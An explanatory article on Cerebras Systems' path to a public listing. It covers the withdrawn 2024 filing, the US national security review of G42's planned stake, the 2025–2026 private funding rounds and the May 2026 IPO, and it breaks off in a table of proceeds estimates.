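# Cerebras's second attempt to go public: the withdrawal of October 2025, the restart of March 2026 and what followed

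## What Cerebras sells and how a company lists its shares in the United States

On 3 October 2025, Cerebras Systems, a Californian maker of artificial intelligence processors, withdrew its plan for an initial public offering (IPO). An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. Five months later, Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Said to Tap Morgan Stanley for IPO Return* (2026) reported a new attempt that could raise about $2 billion as soon as April. Cerebras sold its shares in May at $185 each and raised more than $5.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras' May IPO Raised More Than $5.5 Billion at $185 a Share* (2026).

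In October 2025, Cerebras withdrew paperwork it had filed a year earlier, on 30 September 2024, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator that reviews such documents. Verdict reported that the SEC never declared the filing effective and that nobody bought shares under it. After the withdrawal, Cerebras prepared a separate filing for its May 2026 offering.

### The company and its products

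Andrew Feldman, now the chief executive, founded Cerebras with Gary Lauterbach, Sean Lie, Michael James and Jean-Philippe Fricker. The five had worked together at SeaMicro, a server maker that the chip company AMD bought in 2012. They incorporated Cerebras in April 2016 and based it in Sunnyvale, California, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the last version of the offering document before the company priced its shares.

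Cerebras's founders bet that AI would need a computer designed for it from scratch, and that the main limit on its speed would be the time data spends travelling between chips. Chipmakers normally print many chips on one silicon wafer and cut them apart. Cerebras makes the whole wafer into a single processor, called the Wafer-Scale Engine. Cerebras delivered its first systems in 2020 and a second generation in 2022, to a handful of customers in supercomputing and the life sciences. The founders say the market was not ready. Revenue grew from $24.6 million in 2022 to $510 million in 2025.

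The machines do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training creates an AI model by running large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors. Inference uses the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Training is a large job that ends, while the need for inference grows with every user and request. Language models read and write text in tokens, units about as long as a short word or a piece of a longer one, and sellers of inference commonly charge by the token.

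Cerebras sells speed, which matters to buyers because a model produces its answer one token at a time. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning before it replies, the user waits 100 seconds at 100 tokens a second, but only 10 seconds at 1,000 tokens a second. Cerebras says its systems are up to 15 times as fast as the leading systems built on graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip that Nvidia sells for most AI work. In its filing announcement, Cerebras (2026) cautions that the gain varies with the workload, configuration and model.

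Customers can buy the machines outright. At the time of the IPO, the current processor was the third-generation WSE-3, housed with its cooling and power supply in a system called the CS-3. Several of these systems can be linked to work as one computer. Buyers who want full control of their data, such as governments and national laboratories, install the systems on their own premises. Cerebras also runs the machines for some customers.

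Other customers rent computing power through Cerebras's own cloud service. They can buy inference by the token, rent machines by the week or month for training, or reserve capacity for the long term. Cerebras also sells through the marketplaces of larger cloud companies, including Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft. It has a smaller services business, in which its AI specialists help customers choose a model's design, prepare the data, and train or tune the model.

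Selling a machine brings in revenue all at once, while renting brings in a steadier stream but requires Cerebras to find data centres and pay for equipment before the money arrives. Cerebras warns in its offering document that its revenue has historically come from hardware and that its cloud business is at an early stage. Investors in May 2026 were therefore buying shares in a company that had mostly sold hardware but whose plans were largely for the cloud business.

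### From a confidential draft to the first trade

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first register them with the SEC by filing a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, which describes the company's business, accounts and risks. The main part of the S-1 is the prospectus, the document that investors receive.

The company also hires underwriters, the investment banks that run the sale. They advise on timing and price, bring in investors and collect orders. In what Fidelity's *IPO Glossary* lists as a firm commitment, the banks buy the shares from the company and resell them to the public, so they bear the risk of unsold stock. They earn the difference between the price they pay and the price investors pay. Morgan Stanley led Cerebras's underwriters, whose number grew from 11 in April to 14 by 11 May. The banks also had an option to buy 4.5 million extra shares,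 equal to 15% of the offering, in case orders exceeded supply.

**Confidential submission.** The company usually sends the SEC a draft S-1 that the public cannot yet see. The law firm Cooley (2025) explains that this procedure was at first open only to "emerging growth companies", a legal category with lighter reporting duties, and that the SEC extended it to all companies in 2017. Confidentiality keeps sensitive information from competitors until the offering is almost ready. A company may announce the submission without giving the offering's size or price, as Cerebras did on 1 August 2024. The public learned of Cerebras's early 2026 draft from Bloomberg, which cited unnamed sources.

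**SEC comments.** SEC lawyers and accountants read the draft and send written comments. The company answers them and revises the document, often several times. The general policy is to give every IPO a full review, which typically takes 90 to 150 days, according to the law firm Orrick's *IPO Insights* (2018). The SEC checks whether the disclosure is complete, clear and not misleading. It does not judge whether the shares are a good investment, and the cover of the Cerebras prospectus carries the standard notice that the regulator has neither approved nor disapproved them. The SEC publishes the correspondence at least 20 business days after it finishes the review, according to its *Filing Review Process*.

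Once most of the SEC's comments are settled, the company files the S-1 publicly, together with its earlier drafts. The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* requires this at least 15 days before the road show, the round of formal presentations to investors. Cerebras filed publicly on 17 April 2026, still without a price or a number of shares. Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Is Said to Target Up to $4 Billion* (2026) reported that formal marketing could start on 4 May, 17 days after the filing and two more than the minimum.

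**Meetings with investors.** Cerebras had planned meetings with analysts and prospective investors as early as March, and by 1 May the banks had indications of interest worth more than $10 billion. These gave them a fair idea of demand but were not binding. The company may not accept an offer to buy until the SEC has declared the registration statement effective.

**Price range.** The company then amends the S-1 to state how many shares it will offer and the price range in which it expects to sell them. Investors use the range as a guide when placing orders, and the company can change it as orders come in. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Seeks to Raise $3.5 Billion in US IPO* (2026) reported that Cerebras first offered 28 million shares at $115 to $125 on 4 May. A week later, the company offered 30 million at $150 to $160.

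**Final price and first trade.** When the SEC has no more comments, the company asks it to declare the registration statement effective. The company and its banks set the final price and allocate the shares to investors who placed orders. Trading normally opens the next day, at whatever price buyers and sellers agree on. Cerebras received $185 a share, less the banks' discount. It received nothing more when the shares rose afterwards, because investors were then buying them from each other.

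Founders, staff and early backers usually own far more shares than the company sells in the IPO, and the price could collapse if they all sold at once. They therefore agree to a **lock-up**, a ban on selling for a set time. According to the broker SoFi, a lock-up usually lasts 90 to 180 days and may end in stages. Cerebras's lock-up was staged and ran for at most 180 days from the date of the prospectus.

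Ordinary employees could sell 7.5% of their eligible shares on the first day of trading. They could sell another 7.5% on the second day because the price had met the condition of closing more than 33% above the offer price. Directors, officers and outside holders could sell 15% of theirs only after the first quarterly results. All three groups could sell further portions after the second-quarter results and then every two weeks from 19 August to 28 October, by which date 78.5% of each group's eligible shares had been released. The rest were due for release two trading days after the third-quarter results or at the end of the 180 days, whichever came first. The 180 days had ended by the time the results came out on 12 November.

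A staged release spreads the selling over months, but each holder also has to decide how long to wait. In early November, Pau noted in *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* that the shares had fallen sharply since the IPO, which hurt employees who had kept theirs.

### When a company stops halfway

A company that stops its offering while its draft is still confidential may never have to publish anything. After the public filing, competitors and customers can keep reading its accounts and contracts whether or not the offering takes place. The company can still leave the S-1 pending and amend it later, or ask the SEC to withdraw it.

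Cerebras left its filing pending for a year and then withdrew it. In its withdrawal letter, it asked the SEC to credit the registration fees towards future use, according to Particle.news' *Cerebras Withdraws IPO Filing, Plans to Refile After $1.1 Billion Raise*. A company can file again after withdrawing, and within days Feldman said Cerebras planned to do so with newer figures, according to a CNBC story that Newsio reposted.

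A company cannot leave its S-1 unchanged while it waits for better markets, because the accounts go out of date. Under SEC rules, the latest balance sheet in an IPO filing may generally be no more than about four and a half months old when the registration takes effect. After that, the company must add newer accounts before it can sell shares. Cerebras's 2024 filing had accounts to 30 June 2024 and was never updated, as Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused chip developer Cerebras Systems withdraws estimated $800 million IPO* (2025) noted. On that rule, the figures expired in mid-November 2024. They were 15 months old by the time of the withdrawal, and Cerebras could not have sold shares without thoroughly rewriting the filing.

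Under the same rule, third-quarter accounts become too old for most IPOs in mid-February each year, and companies must then wait for audited full-year figures. A source cited in ION Analytics' coverage of Cerebras expected this to slow the market until early or mid-March, about when news of the company's new attempt got out.

### Timeline, August 2024 to December 2026

- **1 August 2024:** Cerebras announces the confidential submission of its first draft S-1.
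- **30 September 2024:** It files the S-1 publicly.
- **March 2025:** It announces clearance from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which had reviewed a sale of shares to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group and its main customer at the time.
- **Late September 2025:** It raises $1.1 billion privately, at a valuation of $8.1 billion.
- **3 October 2025:** It asks the SEC to withdraw the 2024 filing.
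- **19 December 2025:** Reuters reports preparations for a listing in the second quarter of 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems rekindles IPO plans, targeting early 2026 listing* (2025) relates.
- **January 2026:** Cerebras announces a contract to supply OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with 750 megawatts of computing.
- **Early 2026:** It raises another $1 billion privately, at about $23 billion, and submits a new draft S-1 in confidence.
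- **6 March 2026:** Bloomberg reports the choice of Morgan Stanley and a target of about $2 billion.
- **17 April 2026:** Cerebras files the new S-1 publicly.
- **4 May 2026:** It sets a first price range of $115 to $125.
- **11 May 2026:** It raises the range to $150 to $160.
- **14 May 2026:** The shares, sold at $185, begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange under the symbol CBRS.
- **23 June 2026:** Cerebras publishes its first quarterly results as a listed company and the shares drop, as reported by Wheatley (2026), in *Shares of AI chipmaker Cerebras sink following first earnings report*.
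- **August 2026:** It introduces the CS-4, the successor to the CS-3.
- **About 9 November 2026:** The lock-up ends.
- **12 November 2026:** Third-quarter results and a deal with Microsoft lift the shares by 17%, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*.
- **4 December 2026:** EconoTimes puts the company's contracted work at $25 billion to $26 billion.

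## The first attempt, the national security review and the withdrawal of October 2025

Cerebras began its first attempt to go public on 17 June 2024, when it sent the SEC a confidential draft of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024). The cover listed Citigroup and Barclays but left the exchange, the number of shares and the price blank. Cerebras (2024) announced the submission six weeks later, in a press release dated 31 July. It sent the SEC a third version of the draft on 29 August and filed publicly on 30 September.

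### The filing of September 2024

By the time of its public filing in 2024, Cerebras had eleven banks working on the offering. Citigroup and Barclays led, with UBS, Wells Fargo, Mizuho and TD Cowen alongside them and five smaller firms in junior roles. All but Wells Fargo returned for the 2026 offering, and Morgan Stanley, which had no part in the 2024 filing, took the lead.

Cerebras never set a price range for this offering. The $800 million cited in later reports was an outside estimate from Renaissance Capital's *AI excitement in the IPO market continues* (2024), published on the day of the filing. The week before, Bloomberg had reported a target of $750 million to $1 billion at a valuation of up to $8 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia rival Cerebras Systems files to go public* (2024).

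Cerebras' revenue rose to $136.4 million in the first half of 2024, from $8.7 million a year earlier, and its net loss narrowed to $66.6 million, according to its *Prospectus Summary*. G42, the Abu Dhabi technology group, supplied 87% of that revenue, and Cerebras had reserved 22,851,296 non-voting shares for it to buy later. This planned purchase, which would make Cerebras' main customer a large shareholder, led to the CFIUS review.

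### G42's planned stake and its ties to China

G42 had already invested in Cerebras in 2021, when it paid $40 million through an affiliate for about 1% of the company, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025). In May 2024 it agreed to buy another 22.9 million shares for $335 million, or $14.66 each, according to the notes to the accounts in Cerebras's final 2026 prospectus. Buyers in the previous funding round had paid about $27.74 a share.

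G42 also received an option to buy more Cerebras shares at 17.5% below their market value if it bought between $500 million and $5 billion of additional products and services from the company, with larger orders allowing it to buy more shares.

Press reports described G42's planned stake as more than 5%. It comes to roughly 15% of the shares outstanding at the time, based on the share counts in the company's filings and excluding staff options. The purchase made up about four fifths of a $420 million funding round. The other investors paid their $85 million between July and September 2024, while G42's part had to wait for regulatory approval.

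Officials in Washington were worried about G42's history with China. The group had close ties to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. To get that investment cleared, G42 had to cut ties with Huawei and sign a national security agreement with the US government, according to a Reuters story in CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as U.S. national security review drags on* (2025). Members of Congress had pressed the same point, and Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, said in 2024 that he was "glad to see G42 reduce its investment exposure to Chinese companies", according to NBC Miami's *AI chipmaker Cerebras announces CFIUS clearance, a key step toward IPO*.

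G42 had already made concessions to the US government by the time it agreed to buy the Cerebras shares. The concessions helped its case, but they also put on record that the government had seen a problem.

US export controls are a separate set of rules that govern where the machines may go. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to ship certain advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates. Cerebras had obtained one to send its previous-generation systems to G42 there. But Cerebras' *Risk Factors* explains that every system G42 had bought or ordered was in the United States or due to go there, and so needed no licence. CFIUS was instead considering whether G42 should own part of the company that designs the chips.

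### How the review works

CFIUS is a group of government departments, led by the Treasury, that examines foreign investments in American companies for risks to national security. It can review deals that give a foreign investor control. For companies in sensitive technologies, it can also review smaller stakes that bring a board seat, access to confidential technical information or a say in important decisions.

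Most companies notify the committee voluntarily. They have good reason to, because the committee can open a review on its own initiative and the president can block a deal or order the parties to undo it. Once the committee accepts a notice, it has 45 days for a first review and up to 45 more for an investigation. It can then approve the deal, with or without conditions, or refer it to the president. Parties sometimes gain time by withdrawing a notice, which requires the committee's consent, and filing again.

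Cerebras and G42 filed a joint voluntary notice in July 2024. In September, shortly before Cerebras publicly filed its S-1, they changed the terms of the purchase so that G42 would receive a new series of preferred shares, identical to the original series but without voting rights. They argued that the committee had no jurisdiction over non-voting shares and asked to withdraw the notice.

The IPO could have gone ahead within weeks if the committee had agreed quickly. *Cerebras Likely to Delay Plans of Going Public* (Edwards, 2024) cited a Reuters report of 8 October that the company had scheduled the offering for mid-October but would probably postpone it because of the review. The SEC's 15-day rule would not have allowed a road show before mid-October, given a filing on 30 September.

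### Six months of waiting

The committee did not answer for six months. According to CP24, the stake had appeared close to approval in late 2024, and Cerebras executives hoped that the Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, would approve it quickly. But the change of government added to the delay. The post of assistant Treasury secretary for investment security, the official who oversees CFIUS, was still empty in March.

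The officials already in place had the authority to approve the deal, but several lawyers who handle CFIUS cases told Reuters that G42's past ties to Huawei made doing so politically risky. Job cuts across the federal government had made staff even more cautious. Jim Secreto, a former Treasury and Commerce official in the Biden administration, said staff would naturally want to brief the incoming policymakers and get their approval before moving on a high-profile case.

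Cerebras could in principle have gone public with the review still open, but investors would have had to value the company without knowing whether it would receive $335 million or who would own a large block of its shares. Two of Reuters' sources said that listing before the review ended carried risks, and executives intended to wait for approval.

### What Cerebras obtained in March 2025

Reuters published its story about the delay on 25 March 2025. Two days later, according to the final prospectus, CFIUS granted the request to withdraw the notice. Cerebras announced this on 31 March, saying it had resolved "all open issues" with the committee, as reported in Bloomberg's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). On LinkedIn, Feldman thanked President Trump and the leaders of G42 and the Emirates.

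According to the prospectus, the committee let the companies withdraw their notice because of two changes they had agreed in principle during the first quarter. The first removed G42 from the existing share purchase agreement. The second was that G42 would sign a new agreement for non-voting shares if it still wanted to invest. News reports described the outcome more broadly, as a clearance to sell shares to G42.

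Cerebras and G42 would also remove the price and volume commitments from their May 2024 commercial agreement. The companies had argued that G42's lack of voting rights settled the matter, but they had to loosen their business relationship before the committee consented. This suggests that officials were considering G42's influence as a customer as well as its rights as a shareholder.

G42 never bought the shares. Under the original agreement, either side could end the deal if the purchase had not closed by 15 April 2025, 19 days after the committee's decision. The deadline passed, and the companies signed no new agreement. Reports that the investment was "finally going through", such as EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras*, were wrong. At the IPO price of $185, the shares that G42 had arranged to buy for $335 million would have been worth $4.2 billion.

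### What G42 held at the 2026 IPO

Reports conflict on whether G42 was still a shareholder when Cerebras went public. On 22 December 2025, Semafor reported that G42 no longer appeared on Cerebras's list of investors and described this as a divestment. Neither company had responded to Semafor's questions. Other reports continued to call G42 an investor, often based on the 2024 filing.

Cerebras's prospectus lists five outside investors with more than 5% of its shares as of 31 March 2026: Fidelity, Benchmark, Foundation Capital, Eclipse and Alpha Wave. G42 is not among them, and it does not appear in the pages on dealings with major shareholders. This rules out a large stake, but G42 could still have held the 1% it bought in 2021, because the company had to list only its directors, its executives and holders above 5%. The prospectus is consistent with Semafor's report that G42 sold that 1%,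 but the report is the only evidence of the sale.

Some Abu Dhabi money remained in Cerebras. One of the Alpha Wave funds held about 4.3% of the company before the IPO. Alpha Wave owns that fund's general partner jointly with Lunate, an investment manager in Abu Dhabi. This holding is separate from the purchase that CFIUS examined.

### The withdrawal

The end of the review removed the obstacle Cerebras had cited, but no offering followed. The market was poor at first. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips and had gone public the week before, fell 7% on the day of the CFIUS announcement. Uncertainty over trade policy then slowed new listings until the summer. Cerebras would in any case have needed new financial statements, because those in the S-1 had expired in November 2024.

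On 30 September 2025, exactly a year after the public filing, Cerebras announced its $1.1 billion private round. Feldman told CNBC that the company still wanted to go public and that the round did not signal a preference for private money. Late on Friday 3 October, Cerebras asked the SEC to withdraw the S-1.

Cerebras gave almost no reason for the withdrawal in its letter. It wrote that it "does not intend to conduct the proposed offering" described in the S-1 "at this time", according to SiliconANGLE's *Wafer-scale chip startup Cerebras withdraws IPO filing after $1.1B round* (2025). It also asked the SEC to return or destroy the supplementary material it had provided during the review, according to Particle.news.

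Cerebras later gave a fuller explanation in a statement on LinkedIn, saying the S-1 "had become stale" and no longer reflected the state of the business. It pointed to record revenue in 2024, growth in inference and the new financing. It called the withdrawal an administrative step that would not affect the planned timing of the IPO. Cerebras had never published a date, so outsiders could not check the claim about timing. A spokesperson told CNBC that Feldman considered the prospectus out of date, especially given developments in AI.

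Cerebras's withdrawal letter to the SEC is dated 3 October 2025, and Bloomberg's *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration* (2025) appeared the same day. Some later accounts wrongly date the withdrawal to December 2025, possibly because news of the company's fresh IPO preparations and of G42's exit both came out that month.

### Why Cerebras withdrew when it did

The federal government shut down on 1 October, leaving the SEC with a small staff. A Cerebras spokesperson said the shutdown played no part in the withdrawal, according to Newsio's *AI chipmaker Cerebras withdraws IPO*, and the circumstances support this. A shutdown can delay a company that is ready to sell shares and needs the SEC to declare its filing effective, but Cerebras was nowhere near that point and could have left its S-1 pending until the SEC reopened.

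CFIUS released the companies from its national security review six months before Cerebras withdrew its prospectus in October 2025, and G42's right to buy the shares lapsed soon after the release. The review explains why there was no IPO between October 2024 and March 2025, but this timing makes it a weaker explanation for the withdrawal, which Semafor wrote came amid scrutiny from US regulators.

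Cerebras may have feared that investors would value it less because it depended on one dominant customer, G42. This could help explain why it did not hurry to update the S-1 after March 2025. The new accounts would have shown G42 providing 85% of revenue for the whole of 2024, hardly better than the 87% in the original filing. By waiting, Cerebras could report a different mix of customers.

No direct evidence supports this motive, though, and it fits the date less well. Professional investors had just put $1.1 billion into Cerebras when its reliance on G42 was already public. The company described some of them as major buyers of IPO shares.

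Cerebras's explanation that its filing was outdated is true but incomplete. In its 2024 S-1, the company described inference as a recently released product that might not find a market, and a year later it was presenting inference as the centre of its growth. Its sources of revenue changed less than this suggests, with hardware accounting for 76% of revenue in the first half of 2024 and 70% in 2025.

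The weakness of the explanation is that the S-1 had been out of date for almost eleven months, and Cerebras could have amended it instead of withdrawing it. Amendments to a public S-1 are public, whereas the new confidential draft kept the company's accounts and contracts private until April 2026. This is a clear advantage of withdrawing, though Cerebras has not given it as a reason.

The accounts contain a hint that Cerebras had given up on the first offering well before October. Its policy is to carry the legal and accounting costs of a planned IPO as an asset until the sale, and to write them off if it abandons the plan. The 2026 prospectus lists that asset at zero at the end of 2024 and $0.9 million a year later. The company had evidently stopped treating the money spent on the 2024 filing as preparation for a coming sale, although it may have made that judgement only when it finalised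 the 2024 accounts.

The explanation that best fits the date is that Cerebras had raised enough cash privately. The private round brought in about $300 million more than Renaissance Capital had expected from the IPO, and the withdrawal letter followed within three days. In *AI chip firm Cerebras Systems files to withdraw* (Srivastava, 2025), Josef Schuster, chief executive of the IPO research firm IPOX, said it was "of no surprise" that Cerebras was holding off after such a large fundraising. He thought the decision was specific to Cerebras, since demand for new listings was "exceptionally strong" at the time.

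With the cash, Cerebras could wait while it prepared a better filing. The company still seems to have wanted to go public, as it was preparing a new listing within eleven weeks of the letter.

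## The $1 billion round and the restart of March 2026

Cerebras raised about $2.1 billion from private investors in two rounds between September 2025 and February 2026, more than two and a half times all its earlier private funding. Start-ups name such rounds by letter, and the investors usually receive preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary shares lack.

Cerebras (2025) announced the first round, Series G, on 30 September, three days before it withdrew its IPO filing. The fund manager Fidelity and the investment firm Atreides Management led the round. Cerebras (2026) announced the second round, Series H, on 3 February. Tiger Global, which had also bought shares in September, led that round.

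| | Series G | Series H |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 30 September 2025 | 3 February 2026 |
| Money raised | $1.1 billion | $1.0 billion |
| New shares | 30.4 million | 11.4 million |
| Price per share | $36.23 | $89.02 |
| Valuation before the money | $7.0 billion | about $22 billion |
| Valuation including the money | $8.1 billion | about $23 billion |
| Buyers' part of the company | 13.6% | 4.4% |

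Fidelity invested $700 million in Series G but only $100 million in Series H, according to Cerebras's final prospectus (2026). Benchmark, a venture capital firm with a seat on the board, invested $25 million in Series G and $225 million in Series H. Cerebras named nine investors in February, and all but AMD and Coatue had also appeared in the September announcement. AMD, which had bought the founders' previous business, sells GPUs of its own.

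### What the two valuations mean

Both headline valuations are "post-money", meaning that they include the money raised. The September investors valued Cerebras at $7.0 billion before investing $1.1 billion, which brought the total to $8.1 billion. Their stake is therefore 1.1 divided by 8.1, or 13.6%.

Cerebras's headline valuation rose by $14.9 billion in about four months, to 2.8 times its September level. About $1 billion of the increase was the new cash. The share price rose less, so shares bought in September were worth 2.5 times their purchase price on paper.

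The multiples differ because the number of shares grew. Dividing each valuation by its share price gives about 224 million shares in September and 258 million in February, and Series H accounts for only 11 million of the difference. Much of the rest probably comes from share awards to staff and the warrant OpenAI received with its contract, a right to buy up to 33.4 million shares for almost nothing.

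Valuations of this kind usually count options and other rights to shares as if they were already shares. Only 171 million Cerebras shares existed at the end of 2025, and Series G made up nearly 18% of them.

### What changed between the rounds

Cerebras's valuation rose from about 16 times its 2025 revenue of $510 million in September to 45 times in February, so revenue cannot explain the rise. The big news in between was the OpenAI contract, which Cerebras signed in December and announced in January. Press reports at first put the contract's value at about half of the more than $20 billion that later emerged, according to Stocktwits' *Chip Startup Cerebras Eyes $3B IPO Filing Today*.

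The accounts support that explanation. When Cerebras issued warrants to customers in December, it estimated that its shares were worth $82.02. On that figure, 87% of the increase between the two rounds had taken place by the month of the OpenAI contract, before anyone had paid the Series H price. The estimate is not fully independent evidence, though, because Cerebras finished its 2025 accounts on 31 March 2026, when it already knew what investors had paid in January and February.

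Some employees sold shares just before the price rose. In October, Cerebras offered to buy back staff shares at the Series G price. The offer looked generous at the time, since Fidelity and the other Series G investors had just paid the same price for shares with better rights. By December, Cerebras had bought 2.16 million shares for $78.1 million. At the Series H price, they would have been worth $192 million. The chief financial officer and the chief operating officer each sold about $1 million worth.

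G42 was among the customers that received warrants in December. In January 2026, it used them to buy 1.86 million non-voting shares at one cent each, which gave it about 1% of Cerebras. It is unclear what became of its original 2021 holding, and G42 may have sold the new shares before the IPO.

### Why a private price works as a floor, and why it can fail

IPO buyers have no market price to start from, so they look at what the last investors paid. They also assume that the owners will resist selling for less, because a lower price would leave the newest investors with a paper loss and cut the value of staff shares. A company with $1 billion of new cash can also postpone its IPO if the offers disappoint. In ION Analytics' *Cerebras works toward 2Q IPO launch as business scaled significantly* (2026), two unnamed sources expected Cerebras to seek a premium price because of the $23 billion valuation,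 though demand would decide the final figure.

But the private investors had bought preferred shares, which are safer than the ordinary shares offered to the public. Under the terms in the prospectus, holders of preferred shares get back at least what they paid if the company is sold or wound up, as long as there is enough money. If a buyer had taken over Cerebras at $50 per ordinary share, the Series H investors would still have been due $89.02 a share. Ordinary shareholders have no such protection, so in principle they should pay less.

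The protection would also end in any IPO that raised at least $500 million, because Cerebras's preferred shares would then have to convert into ordinary shares, one for one. The condition set no minimum price, so the existing investors had no contractual right to block an IPO because it was priced below $89.02.

A private price also reflects the views of very few people. The Series H shares made up 4.4% of the company, and Benchmark, Fidelity and Alpha Wave, which already held large stakes, put in 42% of the money. Existing holders have an interest in a high valuation, which raises the value of their stakes. But these three were also risking $425 million of their own and their clients' money, so they had to take the price seriously.

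Cerebras's share price had fallen before, to $14.66 in the 2024 round. That was 47% below the price in 2021, when investors had valued the company at more than $4 billion (DevX, 2024). Mascarenhas and Palazzolo, in *Cerebras, an Nvidia Challenger, Files for IPO Confidentially*, suggested that this discount could attract both private investors and those who took part in the later listing. The prospectus puts the fair value of the same shares at $27.02 in September 2024, so the low price reflected the deal Cerebras had struck in May at least as much as the state of its business.

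Several large AI-related companies had priced their IPOs below the expected range in late 2025, according to The Next Web (2026), and bankers were privately warning that public investors would no longer pay private-market prices for unprofitable infrastructure companies. CoreWeave's shares, however, had risen from $40 at its IPO in March 2025 to $114 just before the Cerebras IPO, according to Peers in *Cerebras IPO Will Test Investor Appetite for AI Chip Startups*.

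The IPO price stayed above the floor. The bottom of the first price range, $115, was 29% above the Series H price, and the final price was more than double the Series H price. Cerebras sold 30 million shares in the IPO for $5.55 billion, compared with 30.4 million shares for $1.1 billion in Series G.

### What was known in March 2026

The public learned of the second attempt gradually, through reports that all relied on unnamed sources. On Friday 19 December 2025, Reuters reported that Cerebras could file as soon as the following week and was aiming to list in the second quarter of 2026. Cerebras confidentially submitted its draft filing on Monday 22 December, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO* (2026), and its shares began trading on 14 May 2026.

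Bloomberg later wrote that Cerebras had filed confidentially "earlier this year", meaning 2026. The December date is more convincing, because it is exact and matches what Reuters had been told to expect. Companies often revise a draft several times, so Bloomberg's sources may have meant a later version.

ION Analytics' sources, speaking after the February round, thought an April launch was feasible, though one said it could slip to June. They expected the public filing in the second quarter. Two said Cerebras was already holding "testing-the-waters" meetings to sound out large investors before formal marketing began. The Information reported the confidential filing on 23 February, according to Newsquawk's *US AI company Cerebras reportedly confidentially files for a US IPO* (2026).

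The filing was already known when Bloomberg published its story on 6 March. Bloomberg added that Cerebras had chosen Morgan Stanley as lead bank and that the offering was expected to raise about $2 billion, with a listing as soon as April.

Bloomberg attributed the size and date to several people, but the new paperwork and the investor meetings planned for March to only one. The paperwork was real, and the meetings fit ION Analytics' account. The size and date turned out wrong despite having more sources. Unlike the filing, they were plans that the company could still change, and Bloomberg had worded them as possibilities.

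Cerebras missed an April listing mainly because of the SEC's rule that an S-1 must be public for at least 15 days before the road show starts. Cerebras published its S-1 on 17 April, so the road show could not start before 2 May. Its audited accounts were not ready until 31 March. Even if it had published them the next day, the road show could not have started until the middle of April, leaving about two weeks of the month to market and price the shares.

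### Morgan Stanley and the other banks

DevX noted in 2024 that neither Morgan Stanley nor Goldman Sachs, the two leading investment banks for technology companies, was working on Cerebras's first offering. In 2026 Morgan Stanley took the top role, but Goldman Sachs was again not involved. Citigroup and Barclays kept leading roles below Morgan Stanley, and UBS moved up to join them.

Neither Cerebras nor Bloomberg's sources explained the choice of Morgan Stanley. The bank had a strong name with technology investors, but it was also a lender to Cerebras. It had provided a $125 million credit line to help finance the company's data centre deals, and the limit was to rise to as much as $850 million after the IPO, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI chip developer Cerebras Systems files to go public* (2026). A lender has an additional reason to want a company's IPO to succeed, because the new capital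 makes the loan safer. Investors had to consider this when weighing the bank's case for the shares.

In the new filing, Cerebras also changed its planned listing from the Nasdaq Global Market, its choice in 2024, to the Nasdaq Global Select Market, which has stricter entry requirements.

### A poor month for new listings

March 2026 was a bad time to start selling a large IPO. There was war in Iran, and software companies' shares had fallen sharply on fears that AI would take their business. Renaissance Capital (2026) counted 34 US IPOs in the first quarter, which raised $9.9 billion in total. Only one raised more than $1 billion. A $2 billion offering would have equalled a fifth of the quarter's total.

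IPO activity began the quarter well and then slowed. Fewer companies filed for an IPO in March than in February, for the first time since the Covid-19 pandemic, according to data from Dealogic cited by ION Analytics. Many candidates were "sitting on their hands", Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Renaissance Capital said that a run of "broken" IPOs, whose shares had dropped below their offer price, had made investors more cautious.

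Global figures look much healthier. Companies around the world raised $211 billion from share sales of all kinds in the quarter, the most for a first quarter since 2021, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Mega IPOs set to test US market depth despite volatility* (2026). IPOs accounted for $44 billion of this, 47% more than a year earlier, although the number of listings fell by 4%. Investors still had money for big offerings but were selective, and much of the growth came from large deals in sectors that the turmoil had mostly spared.

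The US IPO market reopened in April, shortly before Cerebras filed. The VIX, which measures how much investors expect US share prices to move, fell below 20 for the first time in more than a month. Basil and Srivastava (2026) reported that six companies published their IPO filings on 10 April and several others began road shows the following Monday. Even so, Lukas Muehlbauer of IPOX called it a "buyer's market", in which sellers had to price their shares modestly.

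### The public filing of 17 April

The S-1 that Cerebras published in April contained its first full public accounts since 2024. Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026) led with a net profit of $87.9 million for 2025, after a loss of $484.8 million in 2024. SiliconANGLE stressed the 76% revenue growth and the size of the OpenAI contract.

The contract also drew the main criticism. OpenAI had lent Cerebras $1 billion and could become a large shareholder as well as its biggest future customer. Stocktwits noted that some investors were already uneasy about such circular deals, in which AI companies finance one another's purchases.

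Estimates of the offering's size climbed quickly around the time of the filing:

| Date in 2026 | Source | Expected proceeds | Expected valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Bloomberg | about $2 billion | not given |
| 16 April | The Information, via Stocktwits | more than $3 billion | above $35 billion |
| 17 April | Renaissance Capital | up to $2.0 billion | not given |
| 1 May | Bloomberg | up to $4 billion | about $40 billion |
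| 4 May | Cerebras's first terms | up to $3.5 billion | not given |

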